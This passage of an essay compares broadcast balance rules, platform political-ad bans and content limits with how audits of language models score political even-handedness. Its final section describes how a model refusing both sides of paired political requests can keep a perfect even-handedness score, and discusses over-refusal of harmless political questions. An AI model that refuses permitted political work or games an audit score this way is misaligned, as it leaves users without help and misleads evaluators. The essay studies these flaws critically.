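The evidence from after 1987 is better, but mixed. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7 per cent in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. That fits the FCC's account. But music had been moving to FM, so AM stations needed other programming, and national talk shows had become cheaper to distribute. Patricia Aufderheide (1990), in *After the Fairness Doctrine*, found little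 sign that stations had begun covering more controversial subjects. An increase in talk also does not show that any one station's listeners heard more sides.

The doctrine probably did deter some coverage, especially at small stations without lawyers, though no one knows how much. It also added speech that stations would not have aired voluntarily. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to make time for messages about the dangers of smoking, many of which aired free. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Stations no longer owed a reply, so most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too. Cigarette consumption per person, which had been falling, rose again for a few years. Other things affected smoking in those years, but the cigarette companies already had their customers, and the episode is a good reason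 to doubt that silence on both sides leaves a contest unchanged.

### Talk shows and the 2026 guidance

The FCC used to interpret the exemption for news interviews broadly. It refused to exempt *The Tonight Show* in 1960, but in 2006 it accepted the interview portion of the programme, then hosted by Jay Leno, as genuine news. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) notes that the exemption also covered Howard Stern's old radio show.

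In its guidance of 21 January 2026, the FCC told television stations that the Leno decision applied only to Leno's programme. It said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the same exemption from equal time. The FCC considers whether a programme is regularly scheduled, who controls it, and whether its producers choose guests for their newsworthiness or for partisan reasons. Stations that wanted certainty could ask for a ruling.

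There was a case for looking into these programmes, because viewers of the late-night shows heard mostly from one party. According to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*, the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, counted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials as guests on those shows in the last six months of 2025. The count does not establish why. Some Republicans may have declined invitations, and not every official is a candidate.

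Terry and Ugland object to unequal enforcement, as their title indicates. Section 315 covers both radio and television, but the FCC addressed its guidance to television stations, and American talk radio leans heavily to the right. As with Minnesota's ban on political clothing, selective enforcement could make a neutrally worded rule favour one party.

On 11 February the FCC sent a letter of inquiry to ABC's Houston station about Talarico's appearance on *The View*. The FCC asked whether the station had recorded the appearance in its public file, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*. ABC petitioned in May for a ruling that the show was exempt, and the FCC (2026) invited public comments. In *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, Noveck (2026) reports that ABC relied on a 2002 decision in the show's favour and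 that the public submitted more than 77,000 comments.

*The View* had been booking fewer candidates since February, according to Tani (2026) in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. It hosted none in the months before the autumn elections, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The equal-time rule was meant to bring more candidates onto the air, but it had contributed to their absence from the show. Republicans gained no airtime from this, but Democrats probably lost more, since they had been the show's usual political guests.

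Besides the equal opportunities rule, ABC faced early FCC reviews of its own stations' licences, which began after President Trump had repeatedly called for the network to lose them. On 25 November 2026 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, halted the reviews with a preliminary injunction, finding that they were retaliation for speech. Her ruling did not strike down Section 315 or forbid the FCC from threatening ABC over its content, and the FCC plans to appeal, as the media blogger Terence (2026) reports in *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit*. The show's retreat is therefore evidence of what a balance duty does when a hostile regulator enforces it, and the retreat might have been smaller under a regulator the network trusted.

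NPR reports that the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel put an interview with Talarico on YouTube, where Section 315 does not apply, instead of on ABC. Talarico's keenest supporters could easily find it there, but people who watch only broadcast television missed it. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argued to the FCC that the equal-time rule is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media but not others.

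### British practice since 2024

Ofcom usually asks broadcasters to add missing views. In October 2024 it fined GB News, a news channel with many right-wing presenters, £100,000 over an hour-long programme in which Rishi Sunak, while prime minister, answered an audience's questions. Ofcom objected to the lack of a wide enough range of other views in that programme or a linked one, not to the interview itself.

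In a decision about GB News, Ofcom noted that the duty does not require absolute impartiality and weighed it against the channel's freedom of expression, according to the law firm Wiggin. Ofcom (2025) kept the same flexible definition in its March guidance. This flexibility makes room for opinionated channels but makes decisions harder to predict, and two channels may reasonably disagree about what counts as due impartiality.

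Some exclusions in the rules apply to every side. Advanced Television's *UK broadcasters warned on due impartiality* explains that Ofcom bars candidates of every party from presenting programmes of any type during an election period. They can still appear as guests, so viewers can hear their views.

Whether politicians should present news at other times is less settled. In February 2025 the High Court overturned two of Ofcom's decisions against GB News, because Ofcom had applied a rule about news programmes to news items within other programmes. Ofcom then consulted on a wider rule, saying it was essential that audiences can trust broadcast news to be duly impartial. It cited a 2007 discussion in which the industry overwhelmingly wanted to keep the impartiality requirement, which is some evidence that broadcasters don't always see such duties as an unwelcome restriction on what they can say.

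### Bans on political advertising

The closest broadcast equivalent of symmetric blocking is a ban on paid political advertising, which online platforms have since imitated. Britain and several other European countries have one. The British ban covers advertisements by parties and by any group whose aims are mainly political, such as changing the law, regardless of the cause or who is paying. The usual justification is that rich groups would otherwise buy more of the debate than poor ones.

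The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, first considered such a ban in *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001). VgT, a Swiss animal-protection group, wanted to answer the meat industry's television advertising with a commercial that showed pigs in cramped pens and urged viewers to eat less meat. The company that sold the airtime refused the commercial because it was political, and Swiss law prohibited political commercials.

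The court found unanimously that Switzerland had violated VgT's freedom of expression. It accepted that a state may want to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate, but VgT was not wealthy. The court also doubted that there was a pressing need for the ban, because it applied only to radio and television. Although the law treated all political advertisers alike, it allowed advertisements that encouraged people to eat meat, as commercial speech, and banned those that urged people to eat less of it, as political.

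In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013) the court reached the opposite result, by nine votes to eight. The group had made a television advertisement showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements for broadcast refused it because the group's aims were mainly political, without needing to find anything wrong with the film.

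The majority focused more on the rule than on the group. Parliament had examined the ban at length, and British courts had reviewed it carefully. The ban covered only paid advertising on radio and television, so the group could still use newspapers, the internet and ordinary programmes. Parties also had free broadcasts. Exempting small campaign groups might have let rich interests set up front groups. Officials would also have had to judge which groups deserved the exemption, and their decisions could have been arbitrary.

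In a joint opinion, five of the eight dissenters said they could not see how essentially the same ban could be unnecessary in Swiss democracy but necessary in British democracy. They did not think a long parliamentary debate justified the different result. In their view, so wide a ban suppressed speech in the public interest by a group with no power to dominate anything, in the name of protecting public debate.

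The dissenters are persuasive about Animal Defenders' own advertisement, which threatened nobody's fair share of airtime, but the majority is also persuasive that an exemption would be hard to write. AI companies face the same difficulty. The ban narrowly survived because it applied only to paid advertising and allowed the same arguments elsewhere in British broadcasting. Viewers could still have heard about the chimpanzee in an ordinary programme, but a chatbot that refuses a whole political topic offers its users no equivalent.

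### Airtime, licences and answers on request

In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court justified the fairness doctrine by the scarcity of frequencies, since a government that lets one person use a frequency has to exclude others. Airtime is also scarce, because an hour that a station gives to one candidate can't go to another. A chatbot can answer questions about all three Texas candidates at the same time. This weakens the case for holding its maker to a broadcaster's balance duties, but the maker also can't justify silence by claiming that answering one side uses up time for the other.

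Stations also hold public licences, which in America usually last eight years. A regulator can attach conditions to a licence, and can put pressure on a station by threatening to take it away. The makers of general-purpose chatbots do not need a broadcasting licence to answer political questions, so they are protected from the pressure that ABC faced. But their users have no complaints procedure like Ofcom's, and no public record like the file in which American stations list the free airtime they give candidates.

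The biggest difference between a chatbot and a broadcaster is that a chatbot answers requests, while a broadcaster chooses what a large audience will hear. A broadcaster can balance Monday's programme with another on Tuesday. A chatbot's user sees one answer, so a balancing answer in somebody else's conversation doesn't help that user. A chatbot that refuses also turns away a person who has just asked, whereas viewers may never notice that a station has invited no candidates.

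Copying Section 315 literally would also be odd, because someone who asks for Talarico's position on health care has not asked for Crockett's and may not want an equally long account of it. Crockett's supporters could reasonably expect an equally good answer when they ask about her.

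## Social media rules that cover all political content

Social media companies, unlike broadcasters, mostly carry what their users write, so their even-handedness depends mostly on what they remove, what they show less often and which advertisements they sell. A company can apply one rule about conduct, such as a ban on threats or on false claims about how to vote, to everyone regardless of their politics. Or it can reduce all political content, so that it never has to judge which side behaved worse.

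### One conduct rule and unequal sanctions

A conduct rule can lead to more suspensions for one party's supporters even when a platform applies it equally to everyone. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who posts ten links to fabricated news in a month. If 8 per cent of party A's supporters and 2 per cent of party B's do this, the platform will suspend A's supporters at four times the rate, even if its enforcers don't know how anyone votes. To equalize the rates, it would have to excuse some offenders because they support A, or suspend some of B's supporters who had not broken the rule. The blocked share therefore counts only legitimate requests.

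*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that found a gap of about this size on Twitter. From 100,000 users who had shared American presidential election hashtags in October 2020, Mosleh and four colleagues randomly chose 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

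The researchers also looked at which news sites these users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 that published fake news. In case the fact-checkers were biased, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

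When the libertarian magazine Reason discussed the study, it expected readers to question the word "misinformation". That is fair, since whoever defines the word decides who breaks the rule. Using balanced groups removes much of this problem, because liberals alone did not set the standard. But the groups rated whole sites, so an accurate story from a distrusted site counted against whoever shared it.

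The study does not establish why Twitter suspended each account. People who share unreliable news may also be more likely to send spam or threats, and Twitter may also have been stricter with one side. The researchers accept that their results do not rule out bias and that the users they studied do not represent Americans in general. A test for bias would have to compare how Twitter treated users from each side who had done the same thing.

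A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes rather than fact-checkers or suspensions. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) that depends on agreement between users with different views. Those users flagged as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans did not noticeably outnumber Democrats on the site.

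Unequal sanctions are therefore weak evidence of bias, but a company still has to defend the rule it chose. If it banned a harmless habit that happens to be common among one party's supporters, the ban would be unfair even if the company enforced it on everyone.

### Meta's reduction of political content

A company that reduces all political content avoids these arguments, and even the Texas law on viewpoint discrimination would probably have allowed it. Facebook began doing so in February 2021. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), writing for the company in *Political Content in Feeds*, explained that people did not want politics to take over their feeds, although it made up only about 3 per cent of what Americans saw there. Experts cited in KQED's *How to Opt Out of Meta's Political Content Limit* thought that Meta, Facebook's owner, also wanted to distance itself from accusations of political bias.

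Facebook ranks the posts each user could see, partly by predicting how the user will respond. In August 2021 it began giving less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to the chance of a negative response. It did not delete the posts. It applied the new ranking worldwide in July 2022. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, also limited recommendations of political content on Instagram and Threads unless users changed a setting. The limit did not affect posts from accounts users already followed.

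None of these changes depended on party, but they reduced some people's reach more than others'. The first tests exempted official government agencies, so a ministry could promote a policy with its usual reach while critics of the policy lost some of theirs. The limit on Instagram similarly favoured established politicians, who could still reach their existing followers, over new candidates, who needed recommendations to find any.

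*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 5 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to early 2025, and nearly 8 billion reactions to those posts. Reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by about 78 per cent.

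Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post. But the news organisations had not cut back on posting, Facebook had not lost users, and similar declines did not occur on other platforms. Facebook's ranking is by far the most likely cause. In trying to show people fewer political arguments, Facebook had also greatly reduced the audience for news.

It is less clear which outlets lost most. Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality ones did. But internal Meta documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal showed that views of publishers Facebook considered high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose, according to an extract on Election Law Blog. The two accounts use different measures of quality and may cover different periods, so both could be right. If low-quality outlets did lose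 most, and conservatives share more of their stories, the reduction probably hurt conservatives more even though it applied to all political content.

There is much less evidence about civic groups. Facebook stopped recommending civic and political groups in 2021, which must have made it harder for new ones to find members. According to Social Media Today, the internal documents also recorded a fall in charitable donations through Facebook's fundraising tool in the first half of 2022, but other factors may have contributed. Groups that posted about public issues may well have lost readers, as news outlets did, but the figures from Talaga and colleagues do not cover such groups.

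Meta ended the reduction in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory, and relaxed its moderation rules at the same time. Reactions to news rose again, especially to news from low-quality outlets. The reduction had not increased engagement, so Meta had a commercial reason to drop it, and the timing alone does not prove a political motive. Still, campaigners and publishers had spent four years adjusting to a rule that Meta could reverse at any time.

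### Early bans on political advertising

Companies can also leave users' posts alone and refuse only political advertising. Twitter banned paid promotion of political content worldwide in late 2019, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025). Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, argued that politicians should earn their reach rather than buy it. That principle suits politicians who already have an audience. X now allows political advertising in several places but not in the EU, as *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes.

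Facebook and Google temporarily banned political advertising around the 2020 American election. Facebook accepted no new political advertisements in the last week of the campaign, though campaigns could keep running those it had already approved and shown. After the polls closed, both companies stopped all political and social issue advertising to limit false claims about the result. Google's ban lasted until mid-December, and Facebook's continued into January in most of the country.

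The pause disrupted campaigning for two runoff elections in Georgia on 5 January 2021 that would decide control of the US Senate. In Roll Call's *Social media ad ban hampers Georgia Senate runoff efforts* (2020), strategists from both parties complained that it was sapping their campaigns' momentum. On 15 December, Schiff (2020) announced in *An Update on the Georgia Runoff Elections* that Facebook would make an exception for Georgia, after complaints from advertisers "across the political spectrum". Facebook kept its ban everywhere else in the United States and reimposed it in Georgia after the runoffs.

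Brennen and Perault (2021) studied both bans using federal spending records, the platforms' advertising archives and 22 interviews with candidates and strategists. They found little evidence that either ban reduced misinformation. Facebook had said that a week without new advertisements would give fact-checkers time to examine the existing ones. But a search of a large archive of fact checks from the last month of the campaign found only nine that mentioned advertisements, and none dealt with advertisements on Facebook.

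The last-week rule also made some advertisements less useful. A campaign that wanted to tell people "Today is the last day to vote" had to upload the message a week early, when it was false, and Facebook rejected false claims about voting. Some campaigns used vaguer reminders that an election was coming instead.

Brennen and Perault concluded that the bans probably hurt poor campaigns more than rich ones. Large campaigns prepared spare sets of advertisements for different situations, while small ones might prepare one or two. In Georgia, campaigns had enough money to experiment with streaming services and pay local influencers, and one consultant called the disruption a "blessing in disguise". But a candidate for a state legislature said that "the only people that got hurt were the small guys".

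The bans probably also hurt Democrats more than Republicans. In a sample of congressional districts, Democrats spent 43 per cent more on Facebook advertising in 2020, and their party relied more on small donations. These conclusions are tentative because the pandemic had changed campaigning in other ways and more Democrats than Republicans agreed to interviews.

Some users may have welcomed the pause. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021) reports that campaigns and partisan groups spent millions of dollars within weeks of Facebook lifting its ban in Georgia, and that their messages filled some users' feeds. However, the article relied on a small panel, and about 60 per cent of its members had voted for Biden.

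The best evidence of what voters lose under these rules comes from an experiment. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen groups among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

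A summary from the Cato Institute helps explain why. Campaigns showed most of their advertisements to their own supporters, and nearly half of the presidential ones on Facebook asked for money. Even so, the researchers ruled out that six weeks of advertising raised donations by more than $2.50 per person. A smaller increase could still have repaid the campaigns, because the advertisements were so cheap.

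These results weaken the cases both for and against a ban. If online advertising barely changes anyone's mind, a ban prevents little manipulation but also deprives voters of little. However, both presidential candidates were already famous, and the experiment removed advertisements for individual users without stopping any campaign from advertising. A ban could do much more harm to a council candidate whom few voters have heard of.

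### The European bans of 2025

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took effect on 10 October 2025, allows such advertising but requires clear labels and regular reports. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), it also forbids advertisers to profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, and requires users' explicit consent before anyone collects their data for political advertising. Google and Meta, which dominate online advertising in Europe, stopped selling political advertisements there instead of complying.

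Google's reasons, according to Kroeber-Riel (2024) in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, were that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to huge numbers of advertisements, and that there was no reliable data on every local election in 27 countries. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) emphasized the limits on targeting more, which the company said would leave it with a product that did not work for advertisers or users. Both companies said they regretted the loss, and Google acknowledged that cheap online advertising is particularly valuable to smaller campaigns.

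In Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* (2024), a group of European organisations pointed out that Google would still have to identify political advertisements to remove them. This is a good answer to Google's complaint about the definition, because a ban needs a definition as much as a labelling rule does, but it does not address Meta's complaint about targeting.

Meta's ban is also very broad. According to a Meta guide, it covers "discussion, debate or advocacy for or against" the listed topics, so it applies to both sides of an issue. The topics include health, immigration, the environment and civil rights, according to Philea (2025), an association of European foundations. Philea objected that the EU had never meant the regulation to cover charities' appeals for donations. In *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, Who Targets Me predicted that Médecins Sans Frontières,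 UNICEF and others would lose money for their work in Gaza, because charities spend millions of euros a year on Meta advertising to find new donors.

Meta's software also blocked news organisations' advertisements, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025). The software looked for trigger words, so a headline such as "Is socialism on the rise?" could get an advertisement rejected. It also rejected promotions for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. The French newspaper *La Croix* had obtained Meta's certificate for political advertisers, expecting it to help, but the software automatically excluded certified accounts. *La Croix* got its advertisements back after giving up the certificate.

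SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that Meta at first approved none of the ads submitted by the Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf. After Faktograf adjusted its approach, Meta approved most of its ads about Croatian and European politics but rejected all those about Trump, including promotions for articles on his threats towards Greenland. The ban covered all political content, but Meta's software evidently did not treat all of it alike.

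### Advertisers' keyword blocklists

Advertisers use similar lists to choose where their advertisements appear. A shoe company might give its agency a list of words such as "abortion", "election" and "shooting", and software keeps the company's advertisements off any web page that contains one of them. Advertisers call this practice brand safety, and it is meant to stop customers from seeing their names beside upsetting or divisive material.

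An advertiser's list of blocked political terms removes no articles and need not favour a party. But a careful report on abortion law may earn its publisher less than a recipe does, whatever the report concludes. A large newspaper can make up some of the loss from its sport and cookery pages, but a small site that covers only politics cannot. The total loss to publishers is hard to estimate, because an advertiser that avoids one page may spend the same money on another, sometimes in the same publication.

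### Incumbents, newcomers and small organisations

These rules harm both sides about equally in some ways. When a platform bans political advertising, two well-known presidential candidates lose the same tool, and neither seems to lose many votes. Voters of every party also lose a public record of who paid for which ads. When Google left the European market for political ads, it deleted seven years of data on them, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025).

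In smaller races, an advertising ban is more likely to favour candidates whom voters already know. Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2020) found in *Political Advertising Online and Offline* that a much broader range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television in 2018. Among candidates for state legislatures, close to 40 per cent advertised on Facebook and fewer than 10 per cent on television. Travis Ridout, a co-author of the study, said in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help challengers and lesser-known candidates. This evidence is indirect because it shows who advertises on Facebook but does not measure how many votes they would lose under a ban.

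The ban on political advertising on Meta may hurt small local candidates more than established parties, even though it appears to have removed more advertising from the established parties. AlgoSoc reports that centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of political advertising on Meta in eight of ten EU countries. Those parties can still pay for television, posters and newspaper advertisements, and reporters cover them anyway. A candidate for a village council may have needed only a few hundred euros' worth of advertisements on Meta to reach every voter, and no other medium sells that reach so cheaply.

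Hungary is the strongest case of a ban hurting an incumbent. In the first nine months of 2025, the government and its allies paid for 87 per cent of political advertising on Google and Meta, according to Krekó and Molnár's *The Houdini Ads*. Most of that advertising disappeared in the autumn. The ruling party, Fidesz, lost the election of April 2026 after 16 years in power, and Hungarian fact-checkers quoted by UTS thought the ban had helped overall by disrupting the party's propaganda. But the ban can't explain much of the result, because Fidesz was already more than ten points behind in the polls.

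The ban also rewarded people who evaded it. Between October 2025 and mid-February 2026, a pro-government group ran 94 advertisements for nine AI-generated videos, many of them attacks on the opposition leader Péter Magyar. Meta eventually labelled 89 of the advertisements as political, but only after the group had spent about €148,000 on them. Opposition candidates who obeyed the ban could not buy advertisements to respond. The most popular video received 28 million views, while comparable videos without advertising received at most 57,000.

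Outside elections, the burden of these rules differs mostly between large and small organisations. *La Croix*, which belongs to a large publishing group, appealed against some of Meta's rejections and eventually won. *XXI*, a quarterly with a smaller owner, found that one flagged advertisement could paralyse its whole account. Finding out why an advertisement failed, rewriting it and appealing takes each of them much the same work, which uses a far larger share of a small organisation's time and money.

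Groups that can no longer advertise also have to compete for unpaid attention, which favours whoever provokes the strongest reactions. In the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meta's Decision to Stop Serving Political Ads* (2025), European organisations warned that this would disadvantage moderate and non-partisan groups.

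## How audits of language models score silence on both sides

Anyone can test how a language model treats two political sides by asking it to do the same thing for each. In 2023 users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Developers and researchers have since built this comparison into large automated audits that produce a score. If the score reflects only the difference between the two answers, a company can improve it by making the model refuse both requests.

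### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit that uses paired prompts, two versions of one request written from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for one defending Republican health policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prompts and grading instructions so that other developers could use them.

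The audit has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories, questions about the evidence for a position, and questions about whether the model would support it. Another model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the original audit) grades the answers and produces three separate scores:

- Even-handedness is the percentage of pairs in which the model helped both sides about equally. The grader can decide that answer A is better, that answer B is better, or that the two are "similarly helpful", and only the last verdict counts. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.
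- Opposing perspectives is the percentage of answers that acknowledge counterarguments.
- Refusals is the percentage of answers in which the model declines the request. An answer with warnings or apologies is not a refusal if the model still does what the user asked.

Anthropic treats a higher score for opposing perspectives as better. According to its technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader rates hedging from 1 to 5, and an answer rated 5 hedges so much that its position is hard to make out. Such an answer raises the score but would be little use to a student who had to argue one side in a debate.

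The first results, from November 2025, are now dated. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 89. Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66 per cent and also refused most often, in 9 per cent of its answers. Refusals can explain only part of its low score. Each pair has two answers, so the refusals could have spoiled at most 18 per cent of the pairs, but 34 per cent failed.

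### Two refusals in one pair

None of the grader's three options fits a pair in which the model refuses both requests. The closest is "similarly helpful", because neither answer is better than the other, though neither is helpful. Anthropic does not specify in its notes how the grader should score such a pair. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) reused the audit in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and described the third option as "consistent", which would naturally include two refusals.

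Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed those pairs because it gave more weight to whether the two answers had comparable substance. Claude is therefore the better grader for detecting one-sided evasion, but this criterion does not help when both answers are evasive, since two empty answers have comparable substance.

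Results for a newer model suggest that a pair of answers can pass even when both are refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report that accompanied the model, gives it 98.3 per cent for even-handedness and a refusal rate of 2.1 per cent when it ran without a system prompt. That is about 23 failed pairs and about 57 refusals among 2,700 answers. The failed pairs could contain at most 46 refusals, so at least 11 or so must have been in pairs that passed. Claude, the grader, may have passed a few pairs with a single refusal, but it tends to be strict about those, so it probably passed some pairs in which the model had refused both requests.

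If so, a model that serves both sides and one that serves neither can get the same even-handedness score. The table shows the scores of four imaginary models that differ only in what they refuse. Anthropic's audit does not include the last column.

| What the model refuses | Even-handedness | Answers refused | Pairs in which both sides got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One side, in 135 pairs | 90% | 5% | 90% |
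| Both sides, in 135 pairs | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses only one side in 135 pairs of requests, which gives it an even-handedness score of 90 per cent. The developer could raise the score to 100 per cent by teaching the model to answer the requests it refuses, or by teaching it to refuse the other side too, which is levelling down. Only the refusal rate would show the difference, because it would fall from 5 per cent to zero if the model answered both sides and rise to 10 per cent if it refused both.

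Anthropic publishes the refusal rate and states in its notes that an unbiased model would ideally always engage with harmless political requests. But people may look only at the main score. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, for example, gave the even-handedness percentages for six models but none of the refusal rates.

Harris and colleagues' experiment shows how scores for even-handedness and refusal can diverge. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on deliberately partisan articles and tested whether labelling each article with its slant would limit the damage. On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the version trained with labels scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness and refused 0.5 per cent of the time. The original model scored 82 per cent but refused 8.7 per cent of the time, more than any other version. Refusals could explain at most about half of this 17-point gap, because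 even if they had all come in matching pairs, they would have covered only 8.7 per cent of the pairs.

Harris and colleagues also graded each answer's compliance from 1 to 5 and measured asymmetry as the difference between the two grades. That difference is zero both when a model complies fully with both requests and when it refuses both.

### Scores for newer models

Claude Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and refused less than half as often. Mythos 5 had scored 94.9 per cent for even-handedness and refused 5.1 per cent of the prompts. Anthropic traced the improvement to requests for funny political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5, tested with the system prompt that consumers get, refused 4.7 per cent of the prompts, the lowest rate of the three Claude models in that comparison.

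The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handedness scores of 99 per cent. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 different mirror-prompt pairs, and a grader from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. That agrees with Anthropic's figure but hardly confirms it, since a model that fails 8 per cent of pairs still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 36 in a row.

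A difference between models' scores of 98 and 99 per cent means very little, because Anthropic found only 85 per cent agreement in a similar evaluation of paired answers with human graders. Differences in refusal rates are now probably more informative.

The audit also covers mainly American politics, gives every topic equal weight and looks at one answer at a time. Two European studies deal with countries that have more than two main parties. *Polistemics* (2026) scores a model's answers about each party separately and measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Answers about German parties scored between 94 and 99 per cent under ordinary conditions. But when the model's sources lacked the answer, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties. The scores themselves matter as much as the gap, because a model that refused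 questions about every party could have no gap.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle, and Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. But a text can be neutral because it explains both sides well or because it avoids the question, and this classification does not seem to distinguish the two.

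### Refusal as a form of bias

OpenAI grades each answer on its own rather than against a partner. The audit in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model looks for five forms of bias:

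1. dismissing the user's political view
2. amplifying the user's political stance
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side of an issue when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer
5. declining a political question "without a valid justification"

Under this definition, refusing both the liberal and the conservative version of a question counts as two faults. In Anthropic's main score, however, the second refusal can offset the first.

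The size of OpenAI's penalty for a refusal is less clear, because OpenAI published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions. The grader gives each answer a final score from 0 (no bias) to 1. A model that refused everything would avoid the other four faults almost completely, so if the final score were a plain average of the five, it would get about 0.2. That would be somewhat worse than the highest score OpenAI reported for its own models, which was 0.138 for the older o3.

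OpenAI also decides which justifications are valid, using its Model Spec, its own rules for how its models should behave. If those rules required ChatGPT to refuse every question about an election, the audit would not count the refusals as bias. Under this definition, the audit can identify refusals that OpenAI didn't intend, but it can't show whether the intended ones are reasonable.

In the original tests, political refusals were rare. The models more often stated opinions as their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's emotion. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent better than the older models. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias, but that figure includes answers about recipes and homework, so it is a poor measure of how the model treats people who ask about politics.

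### When a refusal is the right answer

Fisher and colleagues evaluated refusal as a general technique instead of auditing one model's refusals. They rated it good on safety, clarity and fairness, but poor on utility and user agency (the user's freedom to get the information they choose). They rated presenting all reasonable views good on utility, fairness and user agency, but poor on safety and clarity, because the answers can be long and make a weak view look credible.

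Both techniques rate well for fairness, so these ratings give a company no reason to choose refusal on fairness grounds. It would have to choose refusal because it is safer or clearer. The ratings are broad judgements, though, and Fisher and colleagues note that refusing only one side can bias the system as a whole.

One audit tested whether models responded suitably to each kind of question. They were supposed to directly answer 44 questions about voting, refuse 30 highly harmful requests, and present several views on matters of political opinion. GPT-4o directly answered 88.6 per cent of the voting questions and refused all the harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more cautious and avoided 16.7 per cent of the questions about universal rights. Those models are old now, but the test handles silence better than a comparison of two sides does, because a model that refuses everything passes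 only on the questions it should refuse.

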